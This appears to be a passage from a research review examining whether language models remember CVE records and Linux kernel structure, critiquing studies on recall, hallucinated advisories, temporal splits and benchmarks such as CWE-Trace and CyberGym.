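Direct tests of recall from a CVE number seem to be rare, and the clearest one is old. Between April and June 2024, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025, *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*) gave ChatGPT the numbers of 100 real CVEs, chosen at random from GitHub's advisory database. They asked for each one's title, affected product, severity, CWE, publication date and description. One evaluator compared ChatGPT's descriptions with the originals and found that 95 were unrelated, three differed in most of their information, and two had a significant connection, but none was mostly right.

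A second evaluator might have categorized a case or two differently, but that would hardly change the conclusion about that version of ChatGPT, because 95 of its descriptions were unrelated. A random sample like this also consists mainly of flaws that few people have written about, so it shows how much a model remembers of the typical record. A sample of famous bugs could give a very different result.

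ChatGPT did far better when given the 100 real advisories and asked for their CVE numbers, getting 94 right. This would be very surprising if it came from memory, because the model could describe almost none of the same flaws from their numbers. Training should, if anything, make it better at describing a flaw from its number, because records usually put the number before the description and models learn to predict what comes next.

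A more likely explanation is that the advisories given to ChatGPT included the CVE number. It is the first field in the sample advisory printed in the paper, and the paper does not mention removing it. The researchers also gave ChatGPT the descriptions it had written itself for the same 100 numbers. The template for those had no field for the CVE number, and ChatGPT gave the original number only once. This is consistent with a leak but is weak evidence for it, because most of those descriptions were made up and matched no real record.

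Zhou and colleagues' results were similar. Their five models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are also well behind current ones, and the highest correctness score was 0.36. The questions were unusually hard because they concerned changes to a record, so a model could know the original flaw and still fail. Further training didn't help much. Two small models trained to prefer the updated versions of the records scored only 0.24 and 0.26 without documents, but 0.83 and 0.88 with a well-designed search of the records.

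With a basic search, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.28, slightly below its score without any documents, because the search hardly ever found the relevant text. CVE records have similar numbers and descriptions, so both search software and models easily mix them up.

Only one of these studies samples CVEs evenly over time. In *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) took 50 serious CVEs for each year from 2016 to 2025 and asked three open models how each flaw could be exploited, giving only its CVE number. They estimated how much of each answer came from the question, any documents supplied and the model itself, but did not mark the answers as right or wrong.

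The method represents each token of the answer as a list of numbers and checks whether the token adds anything new to those in the question. It then repeats the check against the question and the supplied document together. It attributes a token that is new only in the first check to the document, and a token that is new in both checks to the model's internal knowledge.

The shares were roughly the same for every year. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the models answer from general patterns and do not remember individual records. They may well be right, and they report that the models often made things up or answered vaguely when they had no documents. But the similarity across years is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the method counts fluent inventions as internal knowledge. In one case, it attributed 73% of an answer to the model's own knowledge even though the answer described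 the wrong flaw in the wrong product.

None of these three studies shows how accuracy varies with the age or fame of a bug. The results on repeated text suggest that fame should matter a lot. Age should matter less directly, because although old records have had more time to be copied, most are as obscure as most new ones. A test of both effects would sample famous and obscure CVEs from each year, include some invented CVE numbers, and use current models. The leading models of early 2026 could recall particular bug fixes from a task's identifier, so they might do much better than the ChatGPT of 2024, at least on well-known flaws.

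### Invented numbers and wrong flaws

The wrong answer that scored 73% was about CVE-2024-5756, a flaw in a WordPress email newsletter plugin that lets attackers insert their own commands into database queries. Google's Gemma 3 27B instead described a memory error in VMware ESXi, a widely used system for running virtual machines. It named the affected service and explained the consequences without expressing doubt. The model may have filled a gap in its knowledge with a more familiar kind of flaw, though one example can't establish that.

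Mistakes like this are hard to spot because the number is real, so a reader who looks it up has to read the record to notice the mismatch. Invented numbers are easier to catch. Abdullah and colleagues made up 100 CVE numbers, had ChatGPT write an advisory for each, then asked it which CVE each advisory described. It gave a nonexistent number in 90 cases and a real one in the other ten.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT directly whether each of the 100 made-up numbers was real or fake, and it flagged none of them as fake. The evaluator judged 97 of the advisories for made-up numbers plausible, compared with 96 of those for real ones, so the style gave no sign of which numbers were fake. The prompt for writing the advisories required six labelled fields and no other text, which left ChatGPT no obvious place to say that it did not know the CVE. That may help explain the invented advisories,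 but not the answers to the direct question.

Models can also answer incorrectly when they are given the wrong document. Fayyazi and colleagues gave their models the description of a different CVE, and the models generally based their answers on it. For CVE-2024-5756, Gemma described a flaw in another WordPress plugin. A model that remembered the record well could have noticed the conflict. The researchers also found that when ChatGPT's web search was given a nonexistent CVE number, it returned records from other years whose numbers ended in the same digits.

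Ordinary scoring rewards guessing because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. Testers can remove this incentive by subtracting points for wrong answers. On a four-option question, a penalty of one third of a point makes a random guess worth nothing on average, because 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × ⅓ = 0. For an open question about a CVE, a penalty of one point makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

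A tester can also report how readily a model guesses, separately from its accuracy. One measure is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first gives false answers to 60% of the remaining 40, it gives 24 false answers and declines 16 questions. If the second has a rate of 5%, it gives 2 false answers and declines 38. An analyst could rely on the second far more, even though both have the same accuracy.

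### Records that arrive after the cutoff

A model cannot recall a CVE published after its training ended, and the number of those is growing quickly. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

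A model whose training data stopped at the end of 2025 would have missed all 89,749 CVE records published in the first ten months of 2026. In 2025, Fayyazi and colleagues put the total since 1999 at just over 300,000, so roughly a fifth of all CVE records date from those ten months. A model trained on data up to the end of September 2026 would have missed 16,949 records by the end of October.

A model will probably remember records from shortly before its training cutoff less well than you would expect from their dates. These records are in the training data, but other databases, articles and research datasets had little time to copy them, and models remember text better when it is repeated.

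Older records also change. Zhou and colleagues collected 3,332 CVEs from before 2024 that had modified versions published during that year, including 1,060 rated high severity. A model can therefore remember a record perfectly and still give an outdated answer. A tester who grades against today's record will count that as a memory failure, so a fair test of recall needs the version that existed before the model's cutoff.

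A new CVE record can describe old code. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, the monthly rate of reports of severe bugs at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times higher between July and October 2026 than in 2025. As with CVE-2024-41010, models trained before these reports may already have seen much of the faulty code. They would fail any closed-book question about the new CVE numbers, but might still find the flaws if given the code.

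## Knowledge of how kernel subsystems connect

A model may contain a lot of information about the code around a new CVE even if the CVE was not in its training data. The Ptaceks claimed that frontier models encode how the kernel's parts connect. This claim is harder to check than recall of CVE records, because no public database lists the right answers.

### What there is to know

The simplest connections between kernel subsystems are function calls, and a program can extract most of them from the source code. A developer also has to know which code must release each object in memory and when, which locks protect the object, and what each part of the kernel assumes about the others. Much of this isn't written down anywhere.

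A lock makes other threads wait while one thread uses shared data. If one thread holds lock A and waits for lock B, while another holds B and waits for A, both wait forever, which is called a deadlock. *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a deadlock in io_uring, a kernel interface for fast input and output. The normal path took io_uring's lock first and then one belonging to the code that produces status files, while a second path took them in the opposite order. Neither path looks wrong on its own. The fix makes the code try one of the locks and give up if it is busy.

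Mistakes about ownership can survive a careful clean-up. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an automatic rewriting rule moved seven LED drivers to an interface that releases resources when their device goes away. Four of the drivers had registered the LED under a parent device, which outlived the driver's memory, so the registration pointed to memory the kernel had already freed. The converted code compiled without errors or warnings, and the use-after-free bug lasted more than four years.

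A wrong assumption can also cause a crash far from the mistake. In another of Bai and colleagues' cases, the kernel crashed while reading a filesystem's mount options. The cause was in the layer that calls security modules, where the same return value had different meanings in different modules.

### How many bugs lie at the boundaries

Bai and colleagues studied 6,946 fixed bugs found by syzbot, Google's system for crashing the kernel automatically with generated inputs. In 10.3% of cases the fix was outside the directory where the crash occurred, and in 4.2% it was in a different subsystem. Bugs with such distant causes took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the rest.

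These shares measure only the distance between crash and repair. A developer fixing a lock-order bug inside one subsystem may still need to know how another subsystem uses the same locks. Of all the fixes, 10.9% changed a locking or memory-ordering operation, and at least 4.1% repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. One of those earlier fixes had assumed that every network socket of a certain type has an associated object, which isn't true of sockets in one state.

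The syzbot figures don't show whether boundary bugs are more serious than others, but some are very serious. CVE-2024-41010 came from two files in different subsystems. *Copy Fail*, disclosed in 2026, let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. According to LWN's *A security bug in AEAD sockets* (2026), the bug dated from 2017 and depended on the kernel passing its cached copies of files to the encryption code by reference. The encryption code used that memory as scratch space, and either behaviour would have been safe without the other.

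*Toward Understanding Operating System Defects* (2026) cites an analysis that found error rates three to seven times higher in drivers than in other parts of the kernel. One reason may be that drivers rely heavily on interfaces that other developers maintain. Another is that many drivers are hard to test without the physical device.

### Tests that supply the source

Most tests of structural knowledge give the model the code. In a call-graph test, the model has to list the functions that each function calls. *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph Analysis* (2024) includes a short Python program that passes one function to another and then calls the function that is returned. Mistral's large model correctly identified the function that the program ends up calling. The kernel does something similar whenever a driver passes a callback, a function for other code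 to call later, so searching for a function's name won't find all its callers.

Older models often failed to work out such links by themselves. *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs* (2024) tested them on a task that required following three linked steps through the code. Adding comments that stated which functions called which raised StarCoder2-7B's score from 41.6% to 90.8%. The comments made much less difference for GPT-4o, a stronger model, whose score rose from 91.6% to 97.8%.

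*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) ruled out memory by testing agents on newly generated codebases of 27 to 30 files. Agents had 20 actions to explore each codebase and report the links between its files. Of the links Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported, 98% were correct, but it found only half of the existing links. GPT-5.3-Codex found 60%, and 78% of the links it reported were correct. It found 69% of the plain imports, which are stated in the files, but only 15% of the links in which one file calls another's functions at run time. The limit on actions explains some of the misses, because the agents typically opened about half the files. Sapunov ran each model only once per codebase, and stronger models have since appeared.

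Tests on the kernel itself mostly involve repair. *KGym* (2024) tested models on fixing kernel crashes, and even the best models of the time did poorly. *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (2025) describes a benchmark for locating kernel bugs, which showed substantial gaps in reliability. A model that knows how the kernel's subsystems connect can still fail such a test, because it also has to write a working patch or interpret a crash report. Passing doesn't establish that a model has this knowledge either, since it may have read everything it needed in the files.

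### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for structure in a model's internal state with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the code from the numbers the model uses to represent each token. If the probe predicts accurately on examples it was not trained on, the numbers contain information about the property.

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) tested whether models' representations of two tokens show that data flows from one to the other. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) probed for similar links, including whether one statement determines if another runs. These links are all within a snippet the model has just read, so the probes measure how it processes code in its input, not whether it remembers the kernel.

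A successful probe can also be misleading. Karmakar and Robbes (2021) found in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* that BERT, a model trained on English text, did surprisingly well on some of the code tasks. The probe may therefore detect general patterns in text that correlate with the property being tested.

### Tests that withhold the source

There seems to be no public closed-book test of how well models know the kernel's structure. The nearest evidence concerns Python projects. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the identifiers of SWE-bench Verified tasks and revealed the bug descriptions piece by piece, but not the code. Human judges looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet revealed. Every model recalled some details, such as the affected files or functions, on more than 65% of tasks, and parts of the actual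 patch or tests on more than 18%.

The models may have guessed some of the file names, because Python projects often name files after what they do. But the models also relied on familiar layouts when they had access to the code. After Chen and colleagues disguised the projects, success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and more than 80% of the models' extra actions were for navigating the projects.

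Both findings concern popular projects in a benchmark that developers often discuss. The kernel is also popular but far larger, so a model could have learned a lot about its core and almost nothing about an obscure driver.

A direct test would use one kernel version released before the model's training cutoff. The tester would use a program to extract real links, such as "code in subsystem A calls a function in subsystem B", and make false ones by swapping in a different subsystem and checking that no such link exists. The model would classify each link as real or false without access to tools or source code.

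Suppose there are 100 links of each sort, and the model accepts 90 real ones and 40 false ones:

recall = real links accepted / all real links = 90 / 100 = 90%

precision = real links accepted / all links accepted = 90 / (90 + 40) = 69%

A model that accepts everything would score 100% on recall and 50% on precision, so the high recall doesn't by itself show knowledge. ChatGPT's answer of "all three" to the KVM question is weak evidence for the same reason. All three options were true, so a model that habitually agrees would have given the same answer.

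Precision also depends on what share of the links in the question set are real. Most possible pairs of kernel components have no direct link, so a realistic set might contain 900 false links for every 100 real ones. At the same acceptance rates, the model would accept 90 real links and 360 false ones, and precision would fall to 20%. An analyst who used the model to list a component's links would get four wrong answers for each right one.

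The false links have to be plausible. Anyone could reject a claim that a sound driver manages disk quotas, so the wrong subsystem in each false link should be about as well known and as generally useful as the subsystem it replaces. The tester should also include real links that first appeared after the model's training cutoff. The model can't remember those, so if it accepts them as often as the older ones, it is probably judging by plausibility.

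Knowledge of ownership and locking is harder to test because a program can't extract all the answers. Maintainers would have to write statements such as "this field may change only while that lock is held", along with false versions that name the wrong lock. These questions would test security knowledge better than a list of calls, since the worst boundary bugs usually involve a broken rule between two pieces of code that are obviously connected.

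### Heelan's experiments with o3

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) reports an early success with the kernel, but the result does not show that the model remembered how kernel subsystems connect. Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, the kernel's server for sharing files over the SMB network protocol. The benchmark was CVE-2025-37778, a use-after-free bug that Heelan had already found there by hand. The model had no tools and received about 3,300 lines of code, a short description of ksmbd's architecture and an instruction to look for use-after-free bugs.

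In 100 runs, o3 found the bug eight times. Heelan also counted 66 runs that reported no bug and 28 false alarms. The three counts add up to 102, so at least one is wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug three times in 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. Heelan saw a two- to threefold improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to o3, but the difference between three and eight finds could easily be chance.

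Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines, covering all of the server's command handlers. o3 found the known bug in only one of 100 runs, but other output described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. SMB lets two connections share one session. If one connection logs off, the server frees the user's record while the other may still be using it. Heelan put the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50.

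The result is good evidence that o3 could reason about concurrency, because o3 had to recognize that two threads could reach the same object and that nothing made one wait for the other. But it is poor evidence that o3 remembered the kernel's structure, because Heelan had chosen the code and included every function needed to understand the first bug. Knowledge of SMB from training may have helped o3 recognize that connections can share a session, but the supplied code also handled that case.

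Models have improved a lot since then. LWN reported in 2026 that Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes, found 53% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent issues using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human reviewers had missed all of them. Sashiko also reads the code, so this result doesn't measure memory either.

### When the code moves

Even an accurate memory of the kernel goes out of date, because kernel developers don't keep internal interfaces stable. Yang and colleagues found that a typical release changes about 11,400 lines of driver code just to keep up with changes elsewhere. The most widely used support library now serves about 5,300 driver files, so one change to it can affect them all. Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK: Automating Kernel Vulnerability Discovery and Exploit Generation* that changing interfaces also make it hard for human researchers to reproduce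 results on another kernel version.

Old and new arrangements often coexist in the kernel for years. From 2006 to 2017, developers were replacing one function for setting up timers with another, and in 2017 they introduced a third to replace the second. Training data that includes kernel copies from different years will contain all three, and a model may best remember an arrangement the kernel no longer uses.

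Outdated knowledge of these connections can lead a model to introduce a vulnerability. Suppose a refactoring moves the job of freeing an object from the calling function to the function it calls. A model that remembers the older arrangement may wrongly report a memory leak in the caller. If it then adds code there to free the object, the kernel will free the object twice, which is a vulnerability.

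Models with access to the current source still often fail to update outdated code. Yang and colleagues gave models the target kernel's code and documentation and asked them to update old drivers. When the old driver no longer compiled, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each matched the developers' solution on 41% of tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 33%. On the 182 tasks where the outdated usage still compiled, each model matched the developers' solution only about 3% of the time, and DeepSeek left the driver unchanged in 109 of them. Pointing out the outdated calls raised DeepSeek's score on these tasks from 3.3% to 10.4%.

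Exact matching understates the models' ability, because some patches that differed from the developers' were still good. But the reviewers accepted only 10 of the 50 DeepSeek patches they checked in the second group. The models may have repeated old patterns from training, or they may have had no indication that working code needed to change. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

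### What an agent can look up

An agent that can search the current source doesn't need to remember which function calls which, where a structure is defined or which lock a path takes, because it can look these up for the version it is working on. Memory still helps it decide what to look for. In the case of Copy Fail, a human researcher, Taeyang Lee of the security firm Xint, realised that cached file pages could reach the encryption code and that this might be a neglected source of bugs. Xint's AI tool then checked the whole encryption subsystem in about an hour, according to the *Copy Fail* disclosure page. Nobody reported whether the tool would have found the connection unprompted.

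Some kernel rules are harder to look up because developers keep them in their heads. In the mailing-list thread *Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility* (2026), Julia Lawall called for a machine-checkable way to record these invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as "nobody frees this object while the counter is above zero". Theodore Ts'o pointed out that the kernel developer Chris Mason had already written some of them down in instructions for AI reviewers.

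Sashiko builds on those instructions. Its developer, Roman Gushchin, argued in *Introduce Sashiko* (2026) that a short list of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code helps a model find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. *Learning From Developers* (2026) similarly reports a false-positive rate 1.6 times lower with FLINT, a system that checks patches against rules and grew out of a study of ten years of reviews in the memory subsystem. Writing the rules down would make little difference if models already knew them and applied them reliably, though models may know some of them and need a reminder.

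The written guides can also be wrong. Maintainers contributed the ones for the scheduler and the NFS file system, but Mason said in April 2026 that most guides were AI-generated and would turn out to contain mistakes, though not enough to make them useless. Lorenzo Stoakes, who had rejected AI-written documentation for the memory subsystem, insisted that such text needs expert input. A speaker at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), who maintains the guides for KVM and 64-bit Arm processors, reported that they help catch real bugs, but that some claims were wrong from the start and others became wrong when the code changed. Maintainers can correct a guide as soon as they notice an error, whereas changing a model's weights requires more training.

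## Comparing bugs from before and after the training cutoff

A model that remembers past vulnerabilities should do better on them than on vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. A temporal split tests this by sorting bugs by date into an older group, which the model may have read about, and a newer group, which it should not have, and setting the same task for both. Unlike a closed-book test, this method works even when the model is given the code.

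A gap between the groups may be due to chance. Suppose a model finds 60 of 100 older bugs and 50 of 100 newer ones. The standard error estimates how much the 10-point gap would vary if the tester had drawn other bugs of the same kind:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bugs. The usual margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, so the true gap could plausibly lie between −4 and 24 points. With 1,000 bugs in each group, the range narrows to between 6 and 14 points.

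Many papers instead report a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. A higher value doesn't show that the rates are equal, because the test may have included too few bugs to detect a real difference.

### What else changes with the date

The mix of bugs changes over time. If bugs from after the cutoff are harder, the model will score lower on them even if it remembers nothing, and if they are easier, they can hide a real effect of memory. Labels also change, since older records have had more time to be corrected but also to go out of date.

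The training cutoff is often uncertain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Some models have more than one cutoff. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data runs to September 2025, but the data for its later training runs to May 2026. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for several partial cutoffs in each model. It cites earlier work in which a model's knowledge of a subject ended at a different date from the official cutoff, partly because web crawls contain so many old pages.

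A bug's date is also ambiguous because its fix can be public before its CVE record, as with CVE-2024-41010. Sorting bugs by fix date avoids most of this problem, though the faulty code will usually be older than either date.

A second model with an earlier cutoff can help separate memory from difficulty. Suppose model A's training data runs to the end of 2024 and model B's only to the end of 2022, and both models attempt bugs from 2023–24 and from 2025. Neither model's training data includes the 2025 bugs, and only A's could include the earlier ones. If both models score 10 points lower on the 2025 bugs, those bugs are probably harder. If A's score falls by 10 points and B's by 2, the extra 8-point drop is what we would expect if A remembered some of the earlier bugs.

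### CWE-Trace

CWE-Trace, introduced in *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026), provides the most detailed temporal split on kernel vulnerabilities. It covers 417 Linux kernel CVEs, each contributing a pair of samples, the code before and after its security fix, for a total of 834. Two reviewers checked the code and removed changes unrelated to security. Of the samples, 628 come from CVEs up to 2024 and 206 from CVEs of 2025.

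The paper's opening example is CVE-2024-41010, which spans two files. CWE-Trace keeps code from several files together when a bug depends on it.

The models answered two kinds of question about each sample: whether the code was vulnerable, and whether it contained a named type of weakness. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on vulnerable and patched code for both kinds of question, with refusals counted as wrong. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50%.

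| Model | Training cutoff | CVEs up to 2024 | CVEs of 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | about Sept 2022 | 50.2% | 53.9% | +3.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B | Sept 2023 | 40.8% | 41.3% | +0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | about 2023 | 48.2% | 49.8% | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 49.7% | 51.5% | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Dec 2023 | 50.0% | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 49.6% | 51.5% | +1.9 |
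| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Dec 2024 | 51.3% | 50.5% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | about early 2025 | 14.3% | 9.5% | −4.8 |

CodeLlama had the best overall score, 52.1%, barely better than giving the same answer every time. Some models almost did that. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 96% of the older vulnerable samples as vulnerable, but also about 95% of the patched ones. GPT-4.1-mini labelled nearly everything as safe and identified only 6% of the vulnerable samples. Qwen3 4B mostly declined to answer.

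On average, the eight models scored 0.4 points higher on the newer bugs, the opposite of what memory would produce. Zibaeirad and Vieira also fine-tuned three models on five public vulnerability datasets, producing 15 more variants. On the newer bugs, the average score was unchanged for the Qwen3 variants, 0.6 points lower for the Llama variants, and 7.4 points lower for the DeepSeek variants. Two of the five DeepSeek variants account for most of that last drop, and both answered far fewer questions on the newer set. One of them got none of the newer questions right when the question named a weakness type.

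The models also ranked the likely weakness types for each vulnerable sample. The abstract puts exact accuracy on this task below 1.3%, but the results section reports 14.71% for GPT-4.1-mini on the newer set, so the abstract's figure can't be right for both sets. The result on the newer set is better partly because its samples cover only 19 weakness types, compared with 74 for the full dataset.

### The overlap with fine-tuning data

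Zibaeirad and Vieira concluded that contamination, the presence of test items in training data, gave the models no measurable advantage. They based this on the temporal split and on a comparison among the older CVEs. About 60% of the older CVEs also appear in at least one fine-tuning dataset, and fine-tuning should have helped most on these if the models had memorised them.

Fine-tuning didn't consistently help models more on CVEs in the training dataset than on other CVEs. Fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on a dataset called LineVul raised its accuracy by 33.2 points on CVEs in the dataset and by 36.0 points on CVEs outside it, mainly because the model stopped declining to answer. The DeepSeek variants got worse on both groups. Llama 3.1 barely changed on the CVEs in the dataset and got worse on the rest, which could be a slight sign of memory.

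The paper's explanation is that functions with the same CVE number may have little code in common. A fix often changes several functions, and the datasets label all of them with the CVE, including harmless ones. A model could therefore train on functions labeled with a CVE without seeing the vulnerable one. For all eight LineVul CVEs that the researchers checked, the vulnerable function was in the test set, so the model had trained only on safe functions from those CVEs.

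This is a good argument, but the paper's headline figure for it appears to be wrong. The paper estimates that 84% of 281 overlapping samples carry no usable memory signal because they have the wrong weakness type or belong to LineVul. By its own counts, 88 samples have a wrong or unconfirmed type and 49 come from LineVul, which is at most 137 samples, or 49%. Eleven samples are in both groups, so the total is about 126, or 45%.

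Even 45% may be too high, because the researchers applied a finding from eight LineVul CVEs to all 49 samples. A model can also remember that a particular function was vulnerable when the weakness type is wrong, and that is all it needs to answer the first question.

### How far the null result reaches

The comparison of overlapping CVEs concerns only the fine-tuning data. Evidence about what the models read during pretraining has to come from the temporal split, which has several weaknesses.

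Most of the models gave the same answer almost every time, so DeepSeek-R1 would score about 50% on any balanced set of bugs, whatever their age. Its score shows that anything it remembered about the older bugs didn't help it on this task. We can't infer from this how much a stronger model would gain from memory, because a model can only use what it has read if it can connect it to the code in front of it.

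The split is also too small to detect modest effects. With 628 older and 206 newer samples and scores near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, so only a gap of roughly 8 points or more would be significant. The test would probably miss a 5-point gain from memory. The exact threshold depends on how correlated a model's answers to the two halves of a pair are.

The comparison splits bugs at the end of 2024 for every model, although the models' training cutoffs range from 2022 to 2025. Bugs from 2023 and 2024 count as "older" for CodeLlama, even though most of them could not have been in its training data. StarCoder2's developers had tried to exclude kernel code because of its licence. The cutoff for Qwen3 4B is an estimate based partly on its release date, and its training data may have included some fixes for 2025 CVEs. These factors would all shrink any gap between older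 and newer bugs that memory produced.

The newer samples may also be easier to analyse. Their vulnerable code averages 61 lines, compared with 109 for the older samples, and involves fewer files and functions. This difference could have cancelled out a small benefit from memory on the older ones.

Ordered by training cutoff, the changes in the table slightly favour memory as an explanation. CodeLlama, which has the earliest cutoff, improved most on the 2025 bugs, and the two Qwen models, which have the latest, did worse on them. But every change is within the margin of error, and Qwen3 4B's is partly due to more refusals.

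These models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. The largest has about 32 billion weights, and none is nearly as capable as the leading models. CWE-Trace provides good evidence that small models of this generation could not use memorised kernel bugs to classify code, but it provides very little evidence about the frontier models the Ptaceks had in mind.

### Better scores on newer bugs

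As in CWE-Trace, models tested in *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) did slightly better on bugs they could not have seen. The dataset contains about 30,600 Java methods (named blocks of code) linked to 1,740 CVEs. For each model, the paper reports one score for all the test items and another for items from CVEs published after that model's cutoff.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine the precision of the model's alarms with its recall of vulnerable methods:

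F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Cutoff | F1, all items | F1, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mar 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| CodeLlama 13B | July 2023 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | Sept 2024 | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | June 2024 | 0.152 | 0.213 |
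| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | Sept 2024 | 0.138 | 0.186 |

Six of the eight models scored higher on the newer items. CodeLlama's score didn't change, probably because all the test items come from after its cutoff. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older items are harder, which is plausible, but there are other explanations.

The sample for these models contained only 200 methods. If it resembled the whole dataset, about 34 of them were vulnerable, and a model with a recent cutoff might have had only a dozen or so of those in its newer group. The paper gives no significance test. F1 also depends on how common vulnerable methods are, which may well have differed between the two groups. A model that calls every method vulnerable gets an F1 of 0.29 if 17% of the methods are vulnerable and 0.40 if 25% are.

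The comparison also makes the difference between older and newer items harder to see, because "all items" includes the newer ones. Separate scores for items from before the cutoff would have been more informative.

Another result in the paper shows that familiar material can also leak into a test through shared projects. UniXcoder, a small model fine-tuned on part of the dataset, had an F1 of 0.446 when the researchers split the methods at random, but only 0.298 when no project appeared in both the training and test data. A model can learn a project's code without having seen a particular bug, and a temporal split doesn't remove that advantage if the newer bugs come from the same projects.

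In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a 2026 workshop paper from the security conference NDSS, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues set out to explain why models did better on vulnerabilities published after the cutoff. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions, advisories and other text about 192 CVEs published before August 2023 and 192 published after the start of November 2023. The models assessed how urgently an organisation should deal with each vulnerability, including whether attackers were already exploiting it and whether an attack could be automated.

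The average F1 was 0.393 for the older CVEs and 0.437 for the newer ones, with a p-value of 0.075. Al Haddad and colleagues think the models may have learned conflicting information about the older CVEs, since assessments change as attackers develop exploits and vendors release patches. For a new CVE, the model can rely only on the supplied text. This explanation fits the evidence that models give outdated answers about revised records, but the experiment can't confirm it, because nobody outside the companies knows what was in the training data.

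The evidence for the gap itself is also weak. The statistical test treats 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as independent, even though they all share the same CVEs. In a quarter of the combinations, the right answer depended on an imaginary organisation described in the prompt, so remembering the CVE would help little. The labels have problems too. For CVE-2019-2861, the US government dataset used as the answer key lists no exploitation, but the public archive Exploit-DB lists an exploit.

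### Reproducing and repairing bugs

Tasks with a practical outcome should give a clearer picture, since a model can't succeed by always saying "vulnerable". CyberGym contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The model gets a description and the unpatched code and has to produce an input that triggers the bug. The input counts only if it crashes the program before the fix and not afterwards. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, compared success rates for four models:

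| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect, and three of the four rows show almost no difference. But the groups of newer bugs are too small to rule out a substantial effect. For GPT-4.1, the data are consistent with a gap of anywhere from zero to about 8 points, and 8 points would be most of its success rate on the older bugs. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the margin of error is about 7 points in either direction.

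The researchers also collected 139 of the most recent vulnerabilities separately from the rest, so the vulnerabilities from before and after GPT-4.1's training cutoff differ in source as well as age.

GPT-4.1 also attempted the bugs without a description. It triggered 3.5% of all the bugs and 3.5% (five of 142) of those from after its training cutoff. If it had relied on remembered reports, it would probably have done worse on the newer bugs. Five successes are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

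These models failed at most of the tasks. A model that succeeds at nearly all of them has the opposite problem, because it has little room to do better on older bugs. A temporal split is most informative when the success rate is in the middle.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) comes closer to this. An AI agent received the patches for 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and had to trigger each bug. The researchers split the cases by patch date and checked that both groups had similar proportions of the main bug types. One configuration of the agent succeeded on 48.3% of the 58 older cases and 45.2% of the 42 newer ones. A stronger configuration succeeded on 58.6% and 52.4%. Neither drop is statistically significant (p = 0.84 and 0.55), but with so few cases the margin of error is about 20 points.

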